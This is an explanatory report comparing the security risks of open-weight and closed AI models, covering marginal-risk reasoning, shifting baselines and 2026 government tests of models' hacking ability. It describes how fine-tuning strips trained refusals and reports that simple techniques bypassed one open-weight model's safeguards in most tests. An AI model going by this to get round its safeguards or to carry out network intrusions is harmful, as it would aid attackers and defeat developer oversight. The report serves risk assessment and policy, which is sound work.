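# Security risks from open-weight and closed AI models: how severe and how likely

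## What open-weight and closed models are, and what is being compared

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, alter and run. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and everyone else uses it through a service. Models of both kinds can write software, answer questions about biology and produce persuasive text, and people can use any of these abilities to cause harm. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much releasing a model as open-weight adds to the danger.

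Most of the models in this dispute are foundation models, large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. What such a model does depends mainly on its weights. A 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains that weights are the numbers a model uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a typed question. Training sets their values by running the model through a huge number of examples, which for a language model means trillions of word fragments. The model's design and training method also matter, but the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model.

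The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A person who downloads the model's weights pays none of this. Adapting a finished model also takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a new one, and NTIA expected that difference to grow.

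### From closed service to free download

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access to a model. At the first and most restrictive, nobody outside the company can use it. At the second, the public can use it through a single application, such as a chatbot or an image generator. At the third, outside programmers can send it requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API). At the fourth, customers can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more to change how it behaves, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. These four levels count as closed. At the fifth, open-weight level, the developer puts the weights online. The two most open levels add the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

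Most of what the press calls "open source AI" is only open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none included the account of training data that the definition requires. This omission is a real loss for research but matters much less for security, because the weights are enough to run and modify the model.

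A developer can move a model along this range. The French company Mistral offered its Large 4 model through a service on October 6, 2026, and scheduled the release of the weights for October 27. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities were to test it during the three weeks in between. Similarly, the Chinese company Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through an API, and released the weights last. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so it is partly the company's description of its own conduct.

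A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. A closed model also stays closed only while its developer can protect the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Five properties and what each one costs

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, identified five properties that set open-weight models apart: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, release that nobody can undo, and weak monitoring. Each property removes a safeguard against misuse and also brings a benefit, usually for the same reason.

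Anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model can turn customers away or ask for identification. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources similar to a developer's, and note that one open release reaches all four at once. A skilled team can also help novices by publishing an altered model for them to download. The benefit of broader access is that universities, small firms and poorer countries can study and build on models they could not have afforded to train.

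Not everyone who can download a model can run it. The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from these models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. On the general capability index that Mozilla used, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three below. Individuals can rent the hardware instead of buying it, so this barrier is partly financial.

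Customisation weakens the refusals that developers train into their models. A user who holds the weights can train the model further until it answers requests it would have declined, and Bengio and colleagues judge this much easier to do with open-weight models than with closed ones. Tse and colleagues cite research in which even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened the safeguards. The difference between open-weight and closed models is one of degree, since NTIA noted that people also get round closed models' refusals through clever wording or the fine-tuning that some developers sell. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a more lasting defence than the others, because later users cannot simply recover knowledge that the model never had, although they can still supply the missing information themselves.

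The benefit of customisation is that people can fit a model to their own needs. They have adapted open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Kapoor and colleagues add the political benefit that a handful of companies no longer decide alone what a model may say.

A closed service can check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, and it can mark the output as machine-generated. Someone who runs a model on their own or rented computers can leave out these checks and marks. Tse and colleagues expect the loss of marks to make synthetic text, images and video harder for platforms and fact-checkers to recognise, which affects elections most directly. Running a model independently also helps organisations keep data confidential. A hospital or a bank can process its records without sending them to an AI company, and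 a security team can examine its own systems without depending on an outside provider. Amazon (2026) gave customers' wish to run and customise models themselves as a reason for releasing the weights of its Ergo model.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once its weights are published. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can take it offline or correct it for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version but can't make people adopt it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can delete a file. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but a determined person can find another copy. Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point that anyone could shut down. Permanence does help scientists, because they can repeat an experiment on exactly the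 same model years later, while closed developers regularly retire theirs.

The last property, weak monitoring, means that the developer of an open-weight model can't detect abuse, because it has no records of how people use the model. The developer of a closed model can search its records for patterns of abuse, ban the account and sometimes work out who was behind it. Weak monitoring also helps researchers, because the safety measures on closed models can hinder or block legitimate studies of how models misbehave.

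Weak monitoring also distorts the evidence. Companies that monitor their own users are well placed to report misuse, so closed models may appear often in the record because their use is monitored. A lack of reported misuse of an open-weight model is therefore weaker evidence that nobody has misused it.

### The questions NTIA asked in 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a public consultation on powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA opened it on February 26, 2024, with a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, titled *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). "Dual use" refers to models that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters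 (roughly the number of weights), a threshold that Mistral's Large 4 exceeds with a trillion.

The notice asked whether state or non-state actors could find new ways to use available weights to create or worsen security risks, including risks to infrastructure, public health, human and civil rights, democracy, defence and the economy. It also asked how these risks compare with those of closed models and with those of other software and information. Finally, it asked which risks are the most severe and which are the most likely.

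The comparisons matter because a harmful use of an open-weight model does not by itself show that the release made anything worse. The attacker might have done the same with a closed model or a search engine. Only the risk added by the release, called the marginal risk, counts against it. Marginal risk can also vary with the attacker. An intelligence service already employs skilled people and may gain little from a model that would greatly help a lone individual.

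Severity is how much harm an event does if it happens, and likelihood is how probable the event is over a stated period. One risk can be more likely than another but less severe. In an invented example, a commuter owns a $300,000 house and leaves a $500 bicycle outside a station every day. Over a year, the chance that a thief takes the bicycle is 1 in 10, and the chance that fire destroys the house is 1 in 1,000.

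Multiplying harm by probability gives an average yearly loss of $50 for the bicycle and $300 for the house, but this ranking depends on the estimated chance of fire. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the figure for the house drops to $30, below the bicycle's. The commuter cannot tell from experience which figure is right, since most people never lose a house to fire. The chance of a large, rare harm from AI is even harder to estimate, because there are no insurance tables for events such as a pandemic started with a model's help.

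Both quantities depend on the society as well as the model. Tse and colleagues include a society's resilience in their assessment, for example whether companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests. Under their approach, the same model could be acceptable to release in a well-defended society but not in a poorly defended one.

### Who releases open-weight models in late 2026

NTIA's notice listed Google, Meta, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as examples of organisations with publicly available models. All of them are American or European. Chinese laboratories have since taken the lead in open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the highest-scoring open-weight model on December 3, 2026, some months behind the best closed model, Anthropic's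 Claude Fable 5.2. The highest-scoring American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier. Mistral had published the weights of Large 4 in October.

Alibaba's Qwen models have the largest following among people who adapt models. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face in March. By the end of November the number had passed 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Mozilla reported that in August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were open-weight, and that Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. An American rule on publishing weights would therefore not bind the developers of most of these models. OpenRouter's ranking leaves out people who run models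 on their own machines or go directly to a closed developer.

Several kinds of evidence bear on NTIA's questions. Reasoning can establish what a release would have to add to count as a new danger. Tests and experiments measure how well models hack, help with biology or change people's minds under conditions the researchers choose, but they cannot show whether anyone will try to use models in these ways. Records of attacks and election interference show what people have done, but include only what someone noticed. Developers of closed models disclose some of what they find in their own data, but outsiders can rarely check it. Older software and published information provide a baseline for comparison, and experts forecast probabilities where there are too few records to estimate them. NTIA pointed out that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so their results are of little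 help in predicting what the next release will add.

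## How the added risk of releasing weights is worked out

Analysts can't observe marginal risk directly, because they would have to compare the world after a release with one in which the developer kept the weights private, and they can only infer what that second world would be like. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a six-step method for doing this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The steps come from threat modelling, the computer security practice of writing down who might attack a system and how.

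### The six steps

The analyst first names the threat: the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who might try, with what resources. "Cyberattack" is too broad because searching for software flaws and writing malware are separate threats, though Kapoor and colleagues complain that debates about hacking often treat them as one. Second, the analyst establishes how much of the harm already happens without open-weight models. Third, the analyst lists the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law.

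The fourth step is to look for evidence of added risk. An open-weight model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds no risk. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving up a password or money, has to pass the same filters whether a person or a model wrote it. The analyst can also compare releasing the weights with offering the same model through a closed service, but must then test the service's safeguards, since people get round those too. The fifth step is to judge how easily society could build new defences, perhaps with the same models. The sixth is to state the assumptions and the uncertainty.

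Kapoor and colleagues checked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse against the steps and found six of them incomplete. On pandemics, Gopal and colleagues (2023) clearly described the threat of an untrained person obtaining a dangerous pathogen, but they did not examine what such a person could do without a model or compare the model's answers with what is already on the internet. On hacking, Seger and colleagues (2023) wrote about malware in general terms and left out who would use it and how common such attacks already were. Musser (2023) showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but he did not count the cost of spreading it through accounts that platforms fail to delete, which Kapoor and colleagues think probably exceeds the cost of writing it.

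Thiel and colleagues (2023) carried out the one complete study, which covered computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. As a baseline, they found that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and that most of the computer-generated material came from one family of open-weight image models.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. A missing comparison leaves the added risk unknown, which does not mean it is low. One study per threat is also a small sample of the literature. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open-weight models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, so they had some interest in placing the burden of proof on those who warn of danger.

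The method can still show that open-weight models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to two threats. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could adapt an open-weight image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and there were already victims. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used free search tools for years, and defenders could run the same tools on their own systems. When they showed a piece of faulty code to ChatGPT and to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, both found the flaw.

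That second judgement assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, an assumption the sixth step had made explicit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has since reported that two closed models in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Because the 2024 analysis stated its assumption, readers can see which part needs to be redone.

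### From the steps to a sum

Kapoor and colleagues stop short of a number, but their steps translate into a short sum. For each kind of actor, multiply the attempts in a year by the change in the chance that an attempt succeeds, and by the harm that a success does. Add up the results for all the actors. Then subtract the harm that defenders avert because they have the model too:

**added harm per year = sum over actors of (attempts × change in chance of success × harm per success) − harm averted by defenders**

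The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt one attack a year, each successful attack costs the victim $5 million, and a new open-weight model raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from four to six a year, so the release adds $10 million to expected annual harm, raising it from $20 million to $30 million.

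Suppose the same model also adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. This adds $100 million a year in expected harm, ten times as much as the extra crimes do, even though those crimes are close to certain and the disaster will almost certainly not happen in any given year.

This ranking, however, depends on a guess about the added chance of disaster. If the true figure is a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001% a year, the expected harm falls to $1 million a year and the crime becomes the larger risk. The two risks are equal at 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000 a year. As with the fire at the commuter's house, an analyst could not learn from experience whether the true figure is above or below that level.

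Percentage increases alone can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the invented example, the criminals' success rate rises by half. If the chance of the disaster was 1% a year to begin with, it rises only to 1.01%, a relative increase of 1%, yet this smaller increase is the one that costs $100 million.

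An attack usually has several stages, and a model may help with only some of them. Say a criminal group needs a convincing email (which it manages 80% of the time), a way into the network (25%) and a way to collect the money (10%). Multiplying these gives the original 2%. A model that writes perfect emails raises the first figure to 100% but the overall chance of success only to 2.5%. Raising the last figure from 10% to 15% instead brings the overall chance to 3%. A model's score on a single skill is therefore a poor measure of the harm it adds, unless that skill was the one holding attackers back.

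Analysts have begun to do these calculations with real figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement, and then adds the models' effect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes the same steps for hacking. It treats each combination of attacker, target and method as a separate scenario, such as ransomware against small firms, and links the stages of the attack in a network of probabilities.

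The sum also holds the number of attempts fixed, although a release may tempt new people to try. If the 200 groups became 300, all succeeding 3% of the time, expected harm would reach $45 million and the release would have added $25 million instead of $10 million. The benefit to defenders is even harder to estimate, and experts dispute its size. If firms used the model to prevent $12 million of crime a year, the criminal part of the sum would turn negative, but a model that finds software flaws for defenders does nothing to stop a biological virus.

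The change in the chance of success depends on what the attacker would otherwise have used. If a closed service would already have raised the criminals' success rate to 2.8% despite its safeguards, the download adds only 0.2 percentage points, or $2 million a year. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from each of three alternatives: closed models, other technology and smaller AI models, and open-weight models already in circulation. NTIA acknowledged that risks meeting all three conditions were difficult to assess on the evidence it had.

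### Who gains from a download

The same released weights change the chance of success by very different amounts for different attackers. A state with its own leading models, skilled hackers and weapons laboratories gains least per attempt, because it can already use its own model without hiding from a foreign company's monitoring. But a small gain can still matter when each success does a lot of harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a state ran 20 operations a year against infrastructure, each doing $1 billion of damage when it worked. A rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the success rate would add $20 million a year in expected damage, twice the figure for the 200 criminal groups.

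A weaker state probably gains more from downloadable weights than anyone else with comparable ambitions. It can pay for computing and employs some specialists, but it can't train a leading model, and a foreign closed service may refuse to serve it or detect what it is doing. NTIA noted that further training a model for hacking would help most where an attacker runs operations often enough to have its own data and practice networks, which is more likely to be true of a state agency than a hobbyist.

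The same concern may extend to closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. With a closed model, Anthropic can at least close the account of a state program that uses it.

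Criminal groups are numerous and attack often, so even a small gain adds up. They can rent computing power, and using an open-weight model means they don't have to deal with banned accounts. But many already have profitable methods. NTIA suggested that hackers might not find it worth the time and money to rebuild their techniques around a new model, and expected the largest near-term gain to be in phishing and other deception. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, add that switching from a closed model to an open-weight one can be costly for an attacker, because someone has to set it up and supply the computing power. Some attackers will stay with the closed service and try to get around its safeguards.

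Lone individuals start with the fewest resources, so a capable model could in principle improve their chances the most. They are also the most likely to lack the hardware and skill to run and alter a model. They can rent servers and download copies that others have already altered, but they would still need a laboratory to make a biological weapon. NTIA pointed out that information may not be the hardest part, since producing the pathogen also takes equipment and practical experience. The model may therefore help a lone attacker with a step that was not the main obstacle.

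"Lone individual" is a loose category that covers both a teenager and a trained virologist. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes instead: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The virologist has little technical sophistication but a lot of prior knowledge, and benefits from a different kind of help than the teenager does. Zhang argues that developers often don't say which kind of attacker they have in mind, which makes their test results hard to interpret or compare.

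The number of attempts is the least certain part of the estimate, even when the actors are well described. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that open-weight models spread in a decentralised way, which makes it hard to trace their use and so to weigh harms against benefits. When they wrote, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Nobody knows how many of those downloads were by people who intended harm, but even a very small share would matter.

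### Harm brought forward in time

A release may only bring forward harm that would have happened anyway. If a second developer would have published equally capable weights six months later, the first developer's release adds six months of harm. In the invented example, the harm from crime is $10 million a year and the expected harm from the disaster is $100 million a year, so the release adds $5 million and $50 million in total. Ignoring the second release would mean counting the yearly harm indefinitely.

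The capability lag between closed and open-weight models similarly affects the added risk. While a dangerous ability exists only in closed models, attackers face safeguards. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed systems, before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. For hacking, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The lag can reduce the eventual harm, rather than only postpone it, if software companies use the time to repair the flaws that a new model can find.

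Tse and colleagues therefore propose that the amount of testing should depend on how a release compares with closed models. A release that would exceed the best closed models should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, because defenders have had no warning from an earlier model. A release on a par with closed models should get standardised tests, and one well below them should get lighter checks.

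The weakness of the argument from timing is that every developer can make it by pointing to the others. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take into account the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. The forecast can also be self-fulfilling. A rival that releases its weights to keep up might have waited if the first developer had, in which case the first release did more than change when such weights became available.

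### A baseline that rises with each release

The most serious objection to assessing marginal risk is that small increases can add up over many releases. In the earlier example, criminals had a 2% success rate. If ten open-weight models appear one after another and each raises that rate by 0.2 percentage points, every developer can truthfully report that its own release added only $2 million a year in expected losses. After the tenth release, the success rate is 4% and expected losses have doubled from $20 million to $40 million a year, without anyone having decided that the total increase was acceptable.

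The objection has wide support. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive increases in risk can compound into a substantial rise, even when each release looks acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes comparing each open-weight release with the previous one as a slippery slope and bad policy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use different baselines, so a rise in total risk can go unnoticed.

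OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is an example of this comparison. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reasoned that the comparison with existing technology should matter more than before, because OpenAI could do little after publishing the weights. They tested gpt-oss against closed models and open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. OpenAI concluded that the release was not substantially more dangerous than what people could already get. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objected that this standard was "a moving target" and that OpenAI had applied it by its own rules without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. The next developer to make the comparison would start from a higher baseline.

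Closed models are exposed to the same drift. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six companies had written comparisons with other developers' models into their safety policies. Anthropic's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI had a similar provision but promised to stay more protective than the competitor. Microsoft included open-weight models among those it would compare its own with. An open-weight release could therefore weaken the safeguards on closed models, an effect the sum above leaves out.

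Williams and colleagues doubt that the total risk stays the same when a company relaxes its safeguards in this way. For that to be true, attackers would have to know about the competitor's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They illustrate the moral problem with a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have fallen ill without that mine, and some courts would hold all five liable. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* more bluntly describes the argument as a version of "everyone else is doing it" that also makes cooperation between developers harder.

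Comparing a new system with what already exists is normal in other industries, though. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. That rule does not allow risk to rise, whereas the comparison used for AI models allows a small increase with each release.

One response is to measure added risk against a baseline fixed at a particular date. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently state which baseline they used, and recommend that each developer do so. With a fixed baseline, the tenth developer in the example would have to report an added risk of $20 million a year instead of $2 million.

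Measuring from a fixed date shows how the risk accumulates, but it is not enough to decide what the tenth developer should do. Refusing to release would avoid only $2 million, since the other nine models are already out. The rising baseline measures the effect of one decision, while the fixed one is useful for judging whether the total has become intolerable. A fixed baseline also gets harder to use with age, because software, defences and people's skills change, and by 2030 nobody will be able to test attackers in the conditions of 2023.

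The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the edition before Bengio and colleagues' current one, argued that companies or regulators should agree on a stable limit to the total risk they will tolerate before measuring each release against it. It added that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. In the invented example, a government might limit total losses to $30 million a year. The first five releases would fit under that limit, and the sixth could go ahead only if defenders had reduced losses in the meantime. This seems the best answer to the objection, but it requires someone with authority over all the developers, who work in several countries.

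### What NTIA and the International AI Safety Report concluded

NTIA asked for public comment in February 2024, received 332 comments, and published its findings that July. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights "at this time", but to watch for rising risks and keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later. It also advised officials to track the capability lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, because what the closed models can do indicates what open-weight models will soon be able to do.

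NTIA drew cautious conclusions about particular threats. It stated that no model available at the time, open-weight or closed, helped more with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, though later models might if their developers trained them on specialised data or improved their multi-step reasoning. It called the added risk from hacking unclear and thought that models might simply continue a long trend of attack tools becoming easier to get. These findings describe the models of mid-2024 and cannot be assumed to hold for those of late 2026. NTIA foresaw that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model was public, when a restriction would do the least good.

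In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called for developers to test what a malicious user could do with a model after altering it. They say that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Tse and colleagues quote this judgement in support of open release but leave out the condition about capability. Without that condition, the sentence applies to every model, including those people disagree about.

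## Tests of hacking ability in open-weight and closed models

In 2024 NTIA called the added risk from hacking unclear. Tests since then give a better idea of how much a model could raise an attacker's chance of success and how long open-weight models take to match the capabilities of closed ones. Government institutes ran some of these tests, and AI companies and security firms with products to sell ran others.

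In the simplest tests, a model has to solve a single technical problem, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does. In others, researchers give it a known flaw and score how far it gets towards an exploit, a working program or method that takes advantage of the flaw. The most demanding tests use a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, where the model has to move from one machine to the next without human help.

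### The British measurements of July 2026

To measure the lag, testers take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that scored about the same, and count the months between the two release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, applies this method to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Each model attempted 70 narrow tasks. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit people one to three years into a security career, 19 need three to ten years' experience, and eight need more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were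 both four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking.

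The lag of four to seven months comes from these two sets of results. In the institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks than on the narrow tasks because it has fewer networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the knowledge to get past a step or because it fails to keep track of a long operation. If the second explanation is right, the obstacle may disappear soon, since companies that sell coding assistants are working on that problem.

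The closed models in these comparisons all predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed sudden jumps in hacking ability. AISI therefore warned that its figures do not predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jumps.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Someone who runs the open-weight models on rented machines may pay more or less than these prices.

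The cost of a successful attack depends on the model's success rate as well as the cost of each attempt. If one model succeeds once in ten attempts and another seven times in ten, the first costs less per success only if each of its attempts costs less than a seventh as much. Against a real company, every failed attempt also risks alerting someone.

A larger token budget can improve a model's results, though. The Decoder described tests by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours when given two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when given ten million. An attacker with a fixed sum to spend might make up part of the capability lag by running a cheaper model with more tokens, but GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests this does not always work.

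### Exploit tests and Kimi K3

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a copy of the flawed software and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can, with partial credit for partial progress. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

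The order at the top changed on a second test, 285 difficult puzzles in the style of hacking competitions. GPT-5.5 led with 70.5%, ahead of Mythos Preview with 65.6%, Opus 4.8 with 48.4% and GLM-5.2 with 39.3%. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported in June that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on extended tasks at roughly half the running cost, but on ExploitBench it achieved only a little more than half their scores.

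CAISI combines several tests into one overall score, on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks at a given level of difficulty, a model 200 points higher would solve about 76% of them, and a model 400 points higher about 91%. GLM-5.2's hacking score was similar to Opus 4.6's, which again implies a lag of four months.

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results in July, a few days before the planned release of its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had earlier measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so a difference of two or three points between rounds of testing means little.

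Kimi K3 earned credit only for partial progress. It did not gain full control of the target, meaning the ability to run any code there, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. They also got further on The Last Ones, reaching step 28.5 of 32 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3 and step 11 for GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten. One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%, but it does prove that the model can complete the attack. If the true rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

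UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones because nobody defends it, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route to the goal. A real attacker has to get in first and cannot know whether such a route exists. The 88% figure therefore applies only if nobody reacts to the first 19 failures.

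These capability tests ran the closed models with their services' filters switched off. This is the right way to compare the models' capabilities, but the marginal risk of a release depends on what an outsider can get each model to do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks on the network. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the exploit-building tasks. A criminal may therefore get more help from an open-weight model that is four months behind than from a better closed model whose developer blocks the request or the account.

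### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because of the result. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals in Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that, by the company's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's result.

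Japan's AI Safety Institute ran its own tests and also found that GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits was more than double that of the previous model, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). CyberGym seems to be the test that suits GLM-5.3 best, since SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did less well than Western models on other security tests.

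Z.ai also ran the model on 269 real software projects and reported 2,436 flaws, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Finding a flaw is only one step of an attack. The attacker also has to design an exploit for it, as the research group Epoch AI explains. The attacker must then reach a machine that runs the faulty software, get past its other defences, and turn the access into money or damage. Meanwhile, the software's maintainers can use the same list to fix the flaws.

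CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on September 17 and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Later that month, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, as AsiaOne reported. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but that it could also benefit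 defenders.

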